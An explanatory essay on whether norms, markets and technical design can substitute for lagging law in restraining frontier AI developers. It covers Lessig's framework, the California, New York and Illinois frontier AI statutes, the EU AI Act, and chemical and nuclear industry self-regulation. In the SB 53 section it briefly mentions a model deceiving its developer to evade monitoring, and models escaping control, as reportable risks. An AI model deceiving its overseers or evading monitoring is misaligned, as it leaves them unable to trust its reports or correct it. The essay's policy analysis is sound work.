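# Do norms, markets and technical design substitute for lagging law in constraining AI developers?

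## What would it mean for something else to do the work of law?

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. There are not many of them, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Arguments about restraining them mostly concern three harms. People may misuse a model, for instance to break into computer systems or to get help with a biological weapon. Developers may lose control of a model that pursues goals they did not intend. And if a company has poor security, someone may steal the model and use it with few of the company's precautions in place. Much of the harm in each case would fall on people who neither own the company nor buy from it, which is the standard reason for wanting a law.

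*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites mapping work in which regulators focus mostly on the deployment and monitoring of AI systems, so rules often arrive after important design choices have spread and become hard to undo. A common reply is that this delay matters less than it seems, because companies also answer to their peers, customers and insurers, and can build safety into the technology. This reply is hard to assess as it stands because it can mean several things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

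### Lessig's four regulators

The usual vocabulary comes from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (1998), whose essay *The New Chicago School* tried to join economists' accounts of regulation to accounts based on social norms. Lessig (1999) applied the idea to the internet in *The Law of the Horse*, and *Code 2.0* (2006) has the fullest version. Lessig describes four constraints on a person's behaviour. Law threatens punishment by the state, norms bring disapproval from neighbours and colleagues, markets set prices, and architecture, meaning the physical world or, on the internet, software ("code"), makes some acts hard or impossible. A smoker faces all four: age limits on sales, the expectation that one asks before lighting up in someone else's car, the price of a packet, and the smell and addictiveness of the cigarette. Lessig thinks norms constrain smokers more than law does, since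 there are no police dedicated to smoking.

A frontier developer can also face all four. Law would be a statute that fines a company for releasing a model without testing it for dangerous abilities. A norm would be the expectation among AI researchers that nobody releases a model without such testing, provided that staff resign or peers complain when a company does. Market pressure might come from an insurer that charges more to cover a company with weak security; *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for using insurers this way. Architecture would be a data centre whose machines cannot send out files large enough to contain a model.

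The four constraints differ in when they take effect and who has to act. Law and norms punish people afterwards, while a price or a locked door stops them beforehand. Law needs police and courts, and norms need people who notice and object, but a lock works with nobody watching. This is why technical solutions attract people who distrust both governments and companies. But Lessig adds that architectural constraints "have their effect until someone stops them", which matters a great deal for AI. Lessig's dot, which represents whoever is being constrained, is mostly an internet user relying on software that other people wrote, whereas a frontier developer writes its own. The data centre in the example constrains a thief rather well, but it constrains the company only as long as the company chooses not to change it.

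Much technical work on AI safety overlooks this difference because it studies the behaviour of models, not of the firms that make them. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) criticises research on AI alignment and safety for treating the regulation of behaviour primarily as an engineering problem, without a general theory of how technical governance should work.

Lessig's other main point is that law can also act indirectly, by changing the norms, prices or designs that shape behaviour. A government that wants people to wear seatbelts can order them to. It can also fund a campaign that makes going without one shameful, subsidise insurers who give belt-wearers a discount, or require cars that will not start until the driver buckles up. Similarly, a legislature could protect AI company employees who report unsafe practices, make developers carry insurance, or require security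 features in chips.

A norm or a market that seems to be working alone may depend on a statute. Markets nearly always depend on law, because somebody has to enforce contracts and property rights. An insurer who covers a developer against lawsuits sets the premium according to the chance that a court will make the developer pay, and without that chance there would be little to insure. Even proposals for private regulation tend to start with legislation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds shortcomings in tort liability, international governance and controls on computing power, and proposes private governance instead, but its scheme would need a safe harbour, a legal shield against liability for the developers who take part. "Without law" can therefore only sensibly mean without law written for frontier AI, because courts, contracts and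 the general law of negligence still apply.

Lessig also worries that indirect regulation obscures who is responsible. When the US government barred doctors in the family planning clinics it funded from discussing abortion as an option, a patient would probably have taken what the doctor said as medical advice, not government policy. Something similar can happen when officials privately press a company to adopt a safety measure and the company presents it as its own idea. Voters then cannot tell whom to credit or blame, and researchers cannot tell which force produced the measure.

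*Demystifying Lessig* (Mayer-Schönberger, 2008) objects to the role that Lessig's scheme gives the market, and argues that the scheme reduces social problems to separate individual choices and focuses on outcomes at the expense of process. The objection has some force here, because a diagram of a dot with four arrows pointing at it shows the constraints at a single moment. It cannot show a pledge that companies make this year changing the statute that a legislature passes next year.

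### Three questions inside one word

Lessig writes in *The Law of the Horse* that the four constraints may complement each other or compete. Norms, he says, might be the best regulator in a small, close-knit community, with law or the market as "second best substitutes" once the community loosens. A substitute in this sense is whatever does the job when the preferred constraint is missing. Economists use the word differently, and people in AI policy use it in both senses and sometimes in a third, so it helps to have separate names.

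**Replacement** is the everyday sense. Norms, markets or technical design would replace law if, with no AI law in force, they got developers to do what an adequate law would have. Lessig gives the example of car radio theft. A government could deter it with harsh prison sentences, or manufacturers could make radios that work in only one car, which might stop as many thieves at much lower cost. *Governing Hyperobjects* makes a more ambitious claim, that AI is too vast and dispersed for anyone to regulate from outside, and that rules built into the technology, such as smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically), might govern it instead. That may be right about AI as a planetary phenomenon, but the essay concedes that any particular AI system is easy to locate and regulate. A frontier developer is an even more concrete target, with offices, bank accounts and a small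 number of very large data centres.

Economists define substitution by **interaction**, meaning whether law adds more or less when another force is already at work. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) calls two influences substitutes when the effect of each declines as the other grows, and complements when each enhances the other's effect. If neither alters the other's effect, the two are separable and their effects add up.

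**Displacement** occurs when one force weakens or delays another. With AI, the most common worry is that voluntary promises persuade legislators that they don't need to legislate. Displacement can also run the other way, when rules or payments erode good will. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes open with the economist Thomas Schelling's recollection of working in the White House in the early 1950s. Staff came in on Saturdays without complaint because the work felt important. After the President ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, the Saturday meetings virtually disappeared.

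They go on to review fifty experiments and find that incentives crowd out public-spirited motives more often than they strengthen them. In one, 192 German students could contribute to a common pot. Purely selfish players would have given 25 units, but the students gave 37 on average. When the experimenters promised a large bonus to the top contributor, selfish players would have given 50, and the students gave 53. The bonus raised contributions, but the students' generosity beyond self-interest shrank from 12 units to 3, too little to distinguish from zero. In another experiment, an incentive strengthened public-spirited motives. Colombian villagers playing a game about a shared resource took 44% less than selfish players would have, and 55% less once they faced a small fine for taking too much.

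It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI companies. The subjects were individuals playing sharing games, where there was good will to lose, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes say the effect's size in real economies is hard to estimate. A fine might offend a corporation's researchers, though not the corporation itself.

### A test for interaction

Let C stand for compliance, say the percentage of important safety practices that developers actually carry out. It depends on whether there is a law (L) and whether there are strong norms (N), with 0 for the absence of either. The question is whether law adds more with norms than without them, so one compares

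C(L,N) − C(0,N)  with  C(L,0) − C(0,0).

The left side is how much law adds to compliance when norms are present, and the right side is how much it adds when they are absent. Law and norms are complements if the left side is larger and substitutes if it is smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance is 20% with neither, 50% with norms alone and 60% with law alone. Whether the two are complements or substitutes then depends on the compliance rate when both are present.

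| Compliance with both | Law adds, without norms | Law adds, with norms | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 − 20 = 40 points | 95 − 50 = 45 points | complements |
| 70% | 60 − 20 = 40 points | 70 − 50 = 20 points | substitutes |

At exactly 90%, law would add 40 points either way, so there would be no interaction. Medical statisticians use the same arithmetic when they test two treatments at once. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives the interaction as the response rate with both treatments, minus the two rates with one treatment alone, plus the rate with neither. Game theorists call the complements case "increasing differences" (Yildiz, 2024, *Supermodularity*, lecture notes).

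Whether law and norms are complements or substitutes can depend on whether one subtracts or divides. In the 95% case, law raises compliance from 20% to 60% without norms, and from 50% to 95% with them. Law therefore adds more percentage points with norms than without (45 against 40), which makes the two complements, but it multiplies compliance by less (just under two against three), which makes them substitutes. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that the presence and size of an interaction depend on the scale, and *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, notes that even its direction can flip. The latter also reports general agreement that subtraction suits public health, where the absolute number of cases matters. The same reasoning favours subtraction here, since the public cares about how many dangerous lapses a law prevents.

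The table doesn't show whether norms alone are enough. They produce 50% compliance in both rows, but whether that is adequate depends on what an adequate law would achieve and how much damage the other half can cause. The interaction between norms and law has no bearing on either. Norms can nearly suffice even when the two are complements. Suppose compliance is 20% with neither, 25% with law alone, 90% with norms alone and 98% with both. Law adds 8 points with norms and only 5 without, yet norms alone produce 70 of the 78 points gained. Even average compliance of 95% across the industry may be inadequate if one developer ignores the most important precaution.

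The table also leaves out displacement, because it takes the presence or absence of each force as given. Suppose developers sign a pledge that creates the norm, and a reassured legislature drops its bill. Compliance rises from 20% to 50%, so the pledge looks like a success. But law alone would have produced 60%, and law and norms together 95% or 70%. If the bill would otherwise have passed, compliance is lower than it would have been without the pledge. Most of the disagreement about voluntary measures is over whether the law would otherwise have passed, and data on whether companies kept the pledge can't settle that.

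### Why the test is hard to run on AI

Researchers cannot assign frontier developers at random to the four groups and count the outcomes, as they would with patients in a clinical trial, partly because there are too few developers. A handful of companies spread over four groups would leave only one or two in each, and the companies differ in their founders, investors and products as well as in the rules they face.

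It is also doubtful that any of them belongs in the cell marked "no law". Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China all to enact or revise laws on frontier AI that year. Whether or not they did, developers everywhere had reason to plan for legislation. Lessig distinguishes the moment a punishment falls from the moment a person feels the threat of it. A law punishes after the act but restrains before it, and a bill with a decent chance of passing may restrain people before it becomes law. A company that adopts a safety policy while legislators debate whether to require one could be following a norm, trying to head off the bill, or preparing to comply with it, and the policy would look the same in each case.

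Comparing countries with and without AI laws does not isolate the effect of law either. A developer that sells in many countries may find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to maintain several versions of a model. In that case, a European law changes conduct in California, and a company that appears unregulated is in practice following that law. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, describes the field as emerging and fragmented, and notes that global mechanisms with overlapping mandates affect one another. When several of these mechanisms call for roughly the same safety test and a company runs it, there is no obvious way to tell how much each one influenced the company.

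Much of the evidence on compliance comes from the companies themselves. A developer typically chooses which tests to run, runs them and writes the report, so an outsider who counts kept promises is partly counting what the developer chose to disclose. Law affects this evidence as well as companies' conduct. A statute that forces companies to report incidents could make compliance look worse in its first year simply because people can now see the failures.

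Researchers can still look for cases where the effect of one force can be separated from the others. A company may accept a serious loss that no law imposed, abandon a precaution once a rival profits from doing without it, or change its conduct in the month a statute takes effect. Such cases are more useful for refuting strong claims than for measurement. A serious failure that strong norms did not prevent, and that an adequate law probably would have, is strong evidence against the claim that norms can replace law, but it doesn't show how strongly the two interact.

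## How far has law caught up with frontier AI?

The complaint that law lags behind AI covers several separate problems. A legislature may act late, pass a law that leaves much of the danger unaddressed, or pass a good law without providing the staff and penalties to enforce it. Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. California could fine frontier developers seven months before the European Union could, but its fines are far smaller. The EU imposes broader duties but has only just begun to enforce them. The US Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI, though a federal agency is investigating two frontier developers under a power that long predates the technology.

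### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

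A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using a model inside the company. Before releasing a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state summaries of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

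The statute covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as those in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escapes control. The statute does not cover fraud against a thousand pensioners or a chatbot that harms a child.

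New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of California's law, including its thresholds and its definition of catastrophe. They differ mainly in deadlines, checks and penalties.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; final text 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
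| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Agency that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |

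In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these fines. The statutes give people harmed by a model no right to sue, though older law may still provide one.

California's SB 53 turned an industry norm into a legal duty. The state's legislators recorded in the statute that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, and complained that some reported too little. The law makes a large developer liable to a civil penalty if it breaks its own framework.

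The weakness of SB 53 is that it penalizes companies for breaking commitments they write themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law sets no minimum, so a company could publish a framework admitting that it does essentially nothing about the risks the law covers. That is an extreme case, but the text seems to permit it.

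SB 53 holds a large developer to the promises in its own framework. If the developer finds that a new model gives expert help with a biological weapon, and releases it after promising to withhold such models, it violates the law and could be fined up to $1 million. The release may be lawful if the framework promises only to weigh the danger against the benefits. The developer could also change its promise before the release, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In all these cases it must publish a summary of its assessment's findings, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and public safety. That disclosure may restrain the developer more than the fine, because customers, staff and courts can act on it.

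The duty to report incidents also has a gap. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. The same condition applies when a developer loses control of a model. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's best model, the company would not have to report the theft if nobody had yet been hurt. Deception can be reportable without any injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois adopted the same definition of a critical safety incident.

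SB 53 does more for employees. A developer may not punish staff who report evidence of a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities or to a responsible manager. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. But this protection covers only employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

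New York came close to enacting a stricter law. While the RAISE Act awaited signature, Americans for Responsible Innovation praised it for requiring companies to have reasonable safety protocols. The governor then negotiated amendments, with a first signing in December and a second in March (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California in requiring a company to describe and obey its own framework. An audit requirement was also dropped, after what *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes as months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

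New York kept a registration requirement that California lacks. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of who owns it and paying a share of the regulator's costs. Registration involves no judgement about whether the model is safe, but it gives the state an office with its own funding and the power to write further reporting rules, which may prove more important than the fines.

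The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* restored the audit requirement: from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. This addresses the complaint that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their promises under SB 53, but not the complaint about minimum standards, since an auditor can certify that a company followed a weak framework.

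California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous channel for staff concerns, with the same monthly updates to the employee as the Illinois law, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) is wrong to credit Illinois with going further by requiring one. The firm argues more convincingly that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers release their models nationwide and are unlikely to build a separate version for one state.

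Fines on this scale are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that only just counts as large, at $500 million, and 0.01% for one with revenue of $10 billion. A prosecutor could allege several violations at once, but even ten such fines would equal about nine hours' revenue for the $10 billion company.

The agencies are also new. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act on 17 November, six weeks before the act took effect (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). California's first annual summary of incident reports is not due until January 2027 and will be anonymised, so the public will not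 learn from it which company had which failure.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025 these companies have had to keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate security. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if the computing power used to train it exceeds a threshold one-tenth of California's.

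The duty to mitigate goes further than anything in the American statutes because it does not depend on what the company has promised. A developer can show compliance by following the detailed, voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or by meeting the same duties another way. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. For a company with turnover of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, a hundred times New York's highest fine for a single violation. In the biological weapon example, the AI Office could demand stronger safeguards even if the developer had kept every promise in its framework.

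For the first year, though, the duties carried no penalty. The Commission's powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) argues that this made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes supervision before August as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. Mätzler is a partner in a firm that represents model providers, and so saw the change first-hand but also has a commercial reason to tell companies that enforcement has become serious. A request for information is an early step, well short of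 a fine or an order to withdraw a model.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. High-risk systems are mostly applications, such as components of medical devices or software that ranks job applicants, so the delay does not relax the rules on frontier models. But it does show that the EU can postpone a statutory deadline shortly before it arrives, which companies will consider when deciding how much to spend on compliance.

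### Washington and Beijing

The American federal government has mostly relied on requests. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give federal officials access to new models for a 30-day review before public release, according to the Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, participation is voluntary, and companies that take part have no legal duty to act on what the reviewers find.

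Such an order is closer to a government-backed norm than to law in the sense used here. It may still constrain frontier developers, because they want federal contracts and good relations with the White House. But it again raises Lessig's worry that indirect regulation obscures who is responsible.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the federal government has also actively resisted state attempts to regulate frontier AI, even as state bills converge on published safety frameworks. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) warns that some state laws may face challenge under Executive Order 14365 or the White House's national policy framework. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge one in court, and Congress could override the states. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026,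 which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) summarises, would write the state laws into federal law and then bar the states from legislating separately. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any such bill has to get past a president who prefers light regulation.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has acted without a new statute. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

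The FTC's power over "unfair or deceptive" business practices dates from 1938. A company that advertises a safeguard it does not use may deceive its customers, so this power can turn a public promise into something close to a legal obligation. It is better suited to misleading claims and harm to consumers than to the theft of a model or a catastrophe that harms people who never bought anything. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead, it usually seeks an order that governs future conduct, and the company faces penalties if it breaks the order. However, the investigation itself may already be putting pressure on the companies. Anthropic said it could bring significant costs and changes to how its models are designed.

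China regulates public AI services more than the models behind them. Its 2023 interim measures apply to generative AI offered to the public in mainland China and exempt systems developed or used without being offered to the public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the internet regulator, which can order a service to stop. Political content is a central concern of these rules, so they give the state strong control over releases but do not necessarily address loss of control or theft. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The planned standards could cover development before public release, when the current rules mostly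 do not apply.

### Does law lag at all?

Some critics think there is already too much law. American Consumer Institute's *The AI Terrible Ten* describes a "regulatory briar patch" of fear-driven state and local rules that threatens a young industry. Law on frontier AI can still be weak, because states can pass many laws about chatbots, hiring software and deepfakes while leaving the most capable models almost unregulated. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the three frontier statutes focus narrowly on the most severe harms.

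*Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing those of frontier models, and that developers cannot and should not do it alone. This seems right for harms that arise in use, since a hospital regulator knows more than a model developer about how a diagnostic tool could fail on a ward. But no sector regulator is responsible for a model that is stolen before release or escapes control during internal testing.

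*Law Proofing the Future* holds that the general tools of the common law suffice. Common law is the body of rules, including negligence, that judges develop case by case, and it doesn't require anyone to predict the technology. A court can ask whether a developer took reasonable care with a kind of model that did not exist when the last statute passed. SB 53, by contrast, uses a number of computing operations to define which models it covers, and that number may soon pick out the wrong ones. Its drafters evidently knew this, because they told a state department to review the definitions every year.

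Negligence law mostly applies after an injury, and the plaintiff has to prove who caused it. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the developer will blame the criminal, and the RAISE Act expressly preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. A lawsuit is also poor protection against a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. Common law may well keep up with the technology and still apply too late to help in the worst cases. It does not compete with the three new statutes, because they all leave existing legal duties in place.

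Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a different remedy in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), arguing that law should regulate frontier AI companies rather than individual models. A company's security, its treatment of staff who raise concerns and its use of AI for its own research are not properties of any one model, and a rule aimed at the company can still work if training methods change. The state laws already do this in part, through their revenue test and their rules on internal use, but these apply only after a company trains a model above the computing threshold.

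There is also a case for deliberate caution. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, argues similarly that legislators risk entrenching bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait, so California's SB 53 requires companies to produce the information that a better law would need. Some contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that handles incident reports, so they are well informed but not disinterested. The report concedes that California still has to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents.

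This is a good defence of legislating in stages, but it means accepting that the first stage is weak. If an adequate law must set a minimum level of precaution and let an official stop a dangerous release, only the EU's comes close for the frontier AI risks that concern people most, and the Commission has had its powers for four months. The American statutes mainly require companies to disclose what they do and keep the promises they choose to make.

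Until August 2025, no frontier developer in the United States or Europe had legal duties in force under a statute written for its most capable models, and no developer could be fined under such a statute until January 2026. Companies' behavior before then is the closest thing available to evidence of how norms and markets work without law, although many of them could see the legislation coming.

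## What happened when other industries regulated themselves?

The American chemical and nuclear power industries each set up a programme to police itself after a disaster turned the public against it. Most researchers who have studied the chemical programme's effect on pollution think it failed, while the nuclear programme has a reputation as the great success of self-regulation. The two differed in who checked the companies' work and what could happen to a company that did badly.

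### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's main US trade association responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. It had six codes containing over 100 management practices, but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, with no requirement for outside verification, and for at least the first decade the association expelled no one for falling short.

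King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, asked whether shaming, shared values and the exchange of know-how could work without sanctions. They could test this because federal law had required factories to report their toxic emissions since 1987. Their data cover 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same industry.

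The firms that joined were dirtier than others in their line of business. Economists call this adverse selection. When outsiders cannot tell good performers from bad ones, membership is worth most to the bad ones. After an accident, a company with a poor record could point to its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice, a defense that a cleaner company needed less.

Adverse selection explains why members started out dirtier, but not how their performance changed afterwards. In King and Lenox's main models, members improved more slowly than non-members, even after adjusting for how dirty each firm was at the start. The gap was modest, at about a ninth of the standard deviation of firms' yearly changes. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, a method that relies on the few firms that joined or left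 during the period. They were therefore more confident that the programme had not sped up improvement than that it had slowed it.

The chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but that total is not good evidence that Responsible Care worked. After 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped mainly by drawing critics' attention to the firms outside it.

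A firm might join because it expects to have trouble cutting pollution, and simply comparing members with non-members would then make the programme look responsible for a problem the firm already had. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant in question. Their earlier working paper gives the example of Dow Chemical. Pressure over a plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. If the Louisiana plant's pollution then changes relative to that of similar plants, membership is the likely cause, provided that Dow does not carry cleaner methods from one plant to the other.

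The published study covers 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline.

Self-regulation did better on safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, the same two economists found that membership reduced accidents (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). One possible reason is that an explosion injures a company's own staff, wrecks its equipment and makes the news, whereas releasing a few more tonnes of solvent vapour does the company little harm. If so, self-regulation works best on harms that companies already have reason to avoid. That would be discouraging for frontier AI, where much of the potential harm falls on outsiders.

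All of this concerns Responsible Care before it had outside checks. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that the programme made independent certification mandatory in 2005, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's warning is about programmes without it.

### The nuclear industry's institute

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December the utilities that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) was the first in-depth account of the institute. Its title echoes a remark by the head of Detroit Edison, who told his fellow chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". The country had other ways to make electricity, so an accident at one plant could have led to all of them being closed.

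The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations as a possible model for the oil industry. At the time, 26 utilities ran 66 nuclear sites, and the institute inspected each site every two years. A team of about 20 people, many on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks at the plant and several more preparing and reviewing. The institute then graded the site from 1 to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives and showed them everyone's grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it at the meeting, and a 5 led to a shutdown.

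One executive called this "management by embarrassment" in an interview from Rees, quoted in Taylor and Wolak's *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012). It did not always work quickly. At Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, inspectors found managers unwilling to enforce standards, and found serious problems again a year later. After a stern letter and a private meeting with the chief executive failed to resolve the problems, the institute convened an industry panel. The panel's harsh criticism led the company's board to push its top managers into early retirement, and their successors made the changes.

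The institute could not legally close a plant, but the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could. King and Lenox report that the institute twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Insurers inspected the plants too.

Utilities also had financial reasons to operate safely. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, an executive at the institute told Camacho (2026) that restarting a reactor after even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. And because regulators set the price of electricity, a utility had little to gain by taking risks. Taylor and Wolak worried that this was changing as more plants sold power on open markets. A reactor's power cost $15 per megawatt-hour to produce and normally sold for $50 to $60, but in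 Texas in the summer of 2011 the price reached $3,000. At that price, an owner would have had a strong reason to keep a reactor running despite doubts about a pump.

The institute's inspections depended on secrecy. It originally circulated its reports throughout the industry, and inspectors softened their criticism because chief executives were nervous about what the reports might reveal. The reports became more candid once the institute sent them only to the plant's owner. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), an audit for Congress, found that this secrecy left the public less informed. In about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided against issuing a public safety notice because the institute had already warned the utilities privately. One case involved faulty pressure-relief valves at three plants. The auditors found no evidence that the NRC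 was using the institute's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although in 1982 it had cut back one type of special inspection because the institute was doing similar work.

The institute's effect is hard to measure because every nuclear utility joined, which leaves no non-members for comparison. American reactors produced less than half of their potential output in the early 1970s and about 91% in 2010, unplanned outages became rarer, and there has been no major accident since Three Mile Island. But Taylor and Wolak list other plausible causes of these improvements, including mergers that put more plants under experienced operators and pricing schemes that rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. The evidence that the institute worked is therefore weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution, though people often cite both with equal confidence.

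The arrangement is now under some strain. Camacho reports that several reactor start-ups are reluctant to join the institute. As of April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot scheme for new reactors had entered its programme for suppliers. Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. The NRC plans fewer inspections, and its chair defends this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That culture developed among companies under NRC oversight, and most of the newcomers have never built a reactor.

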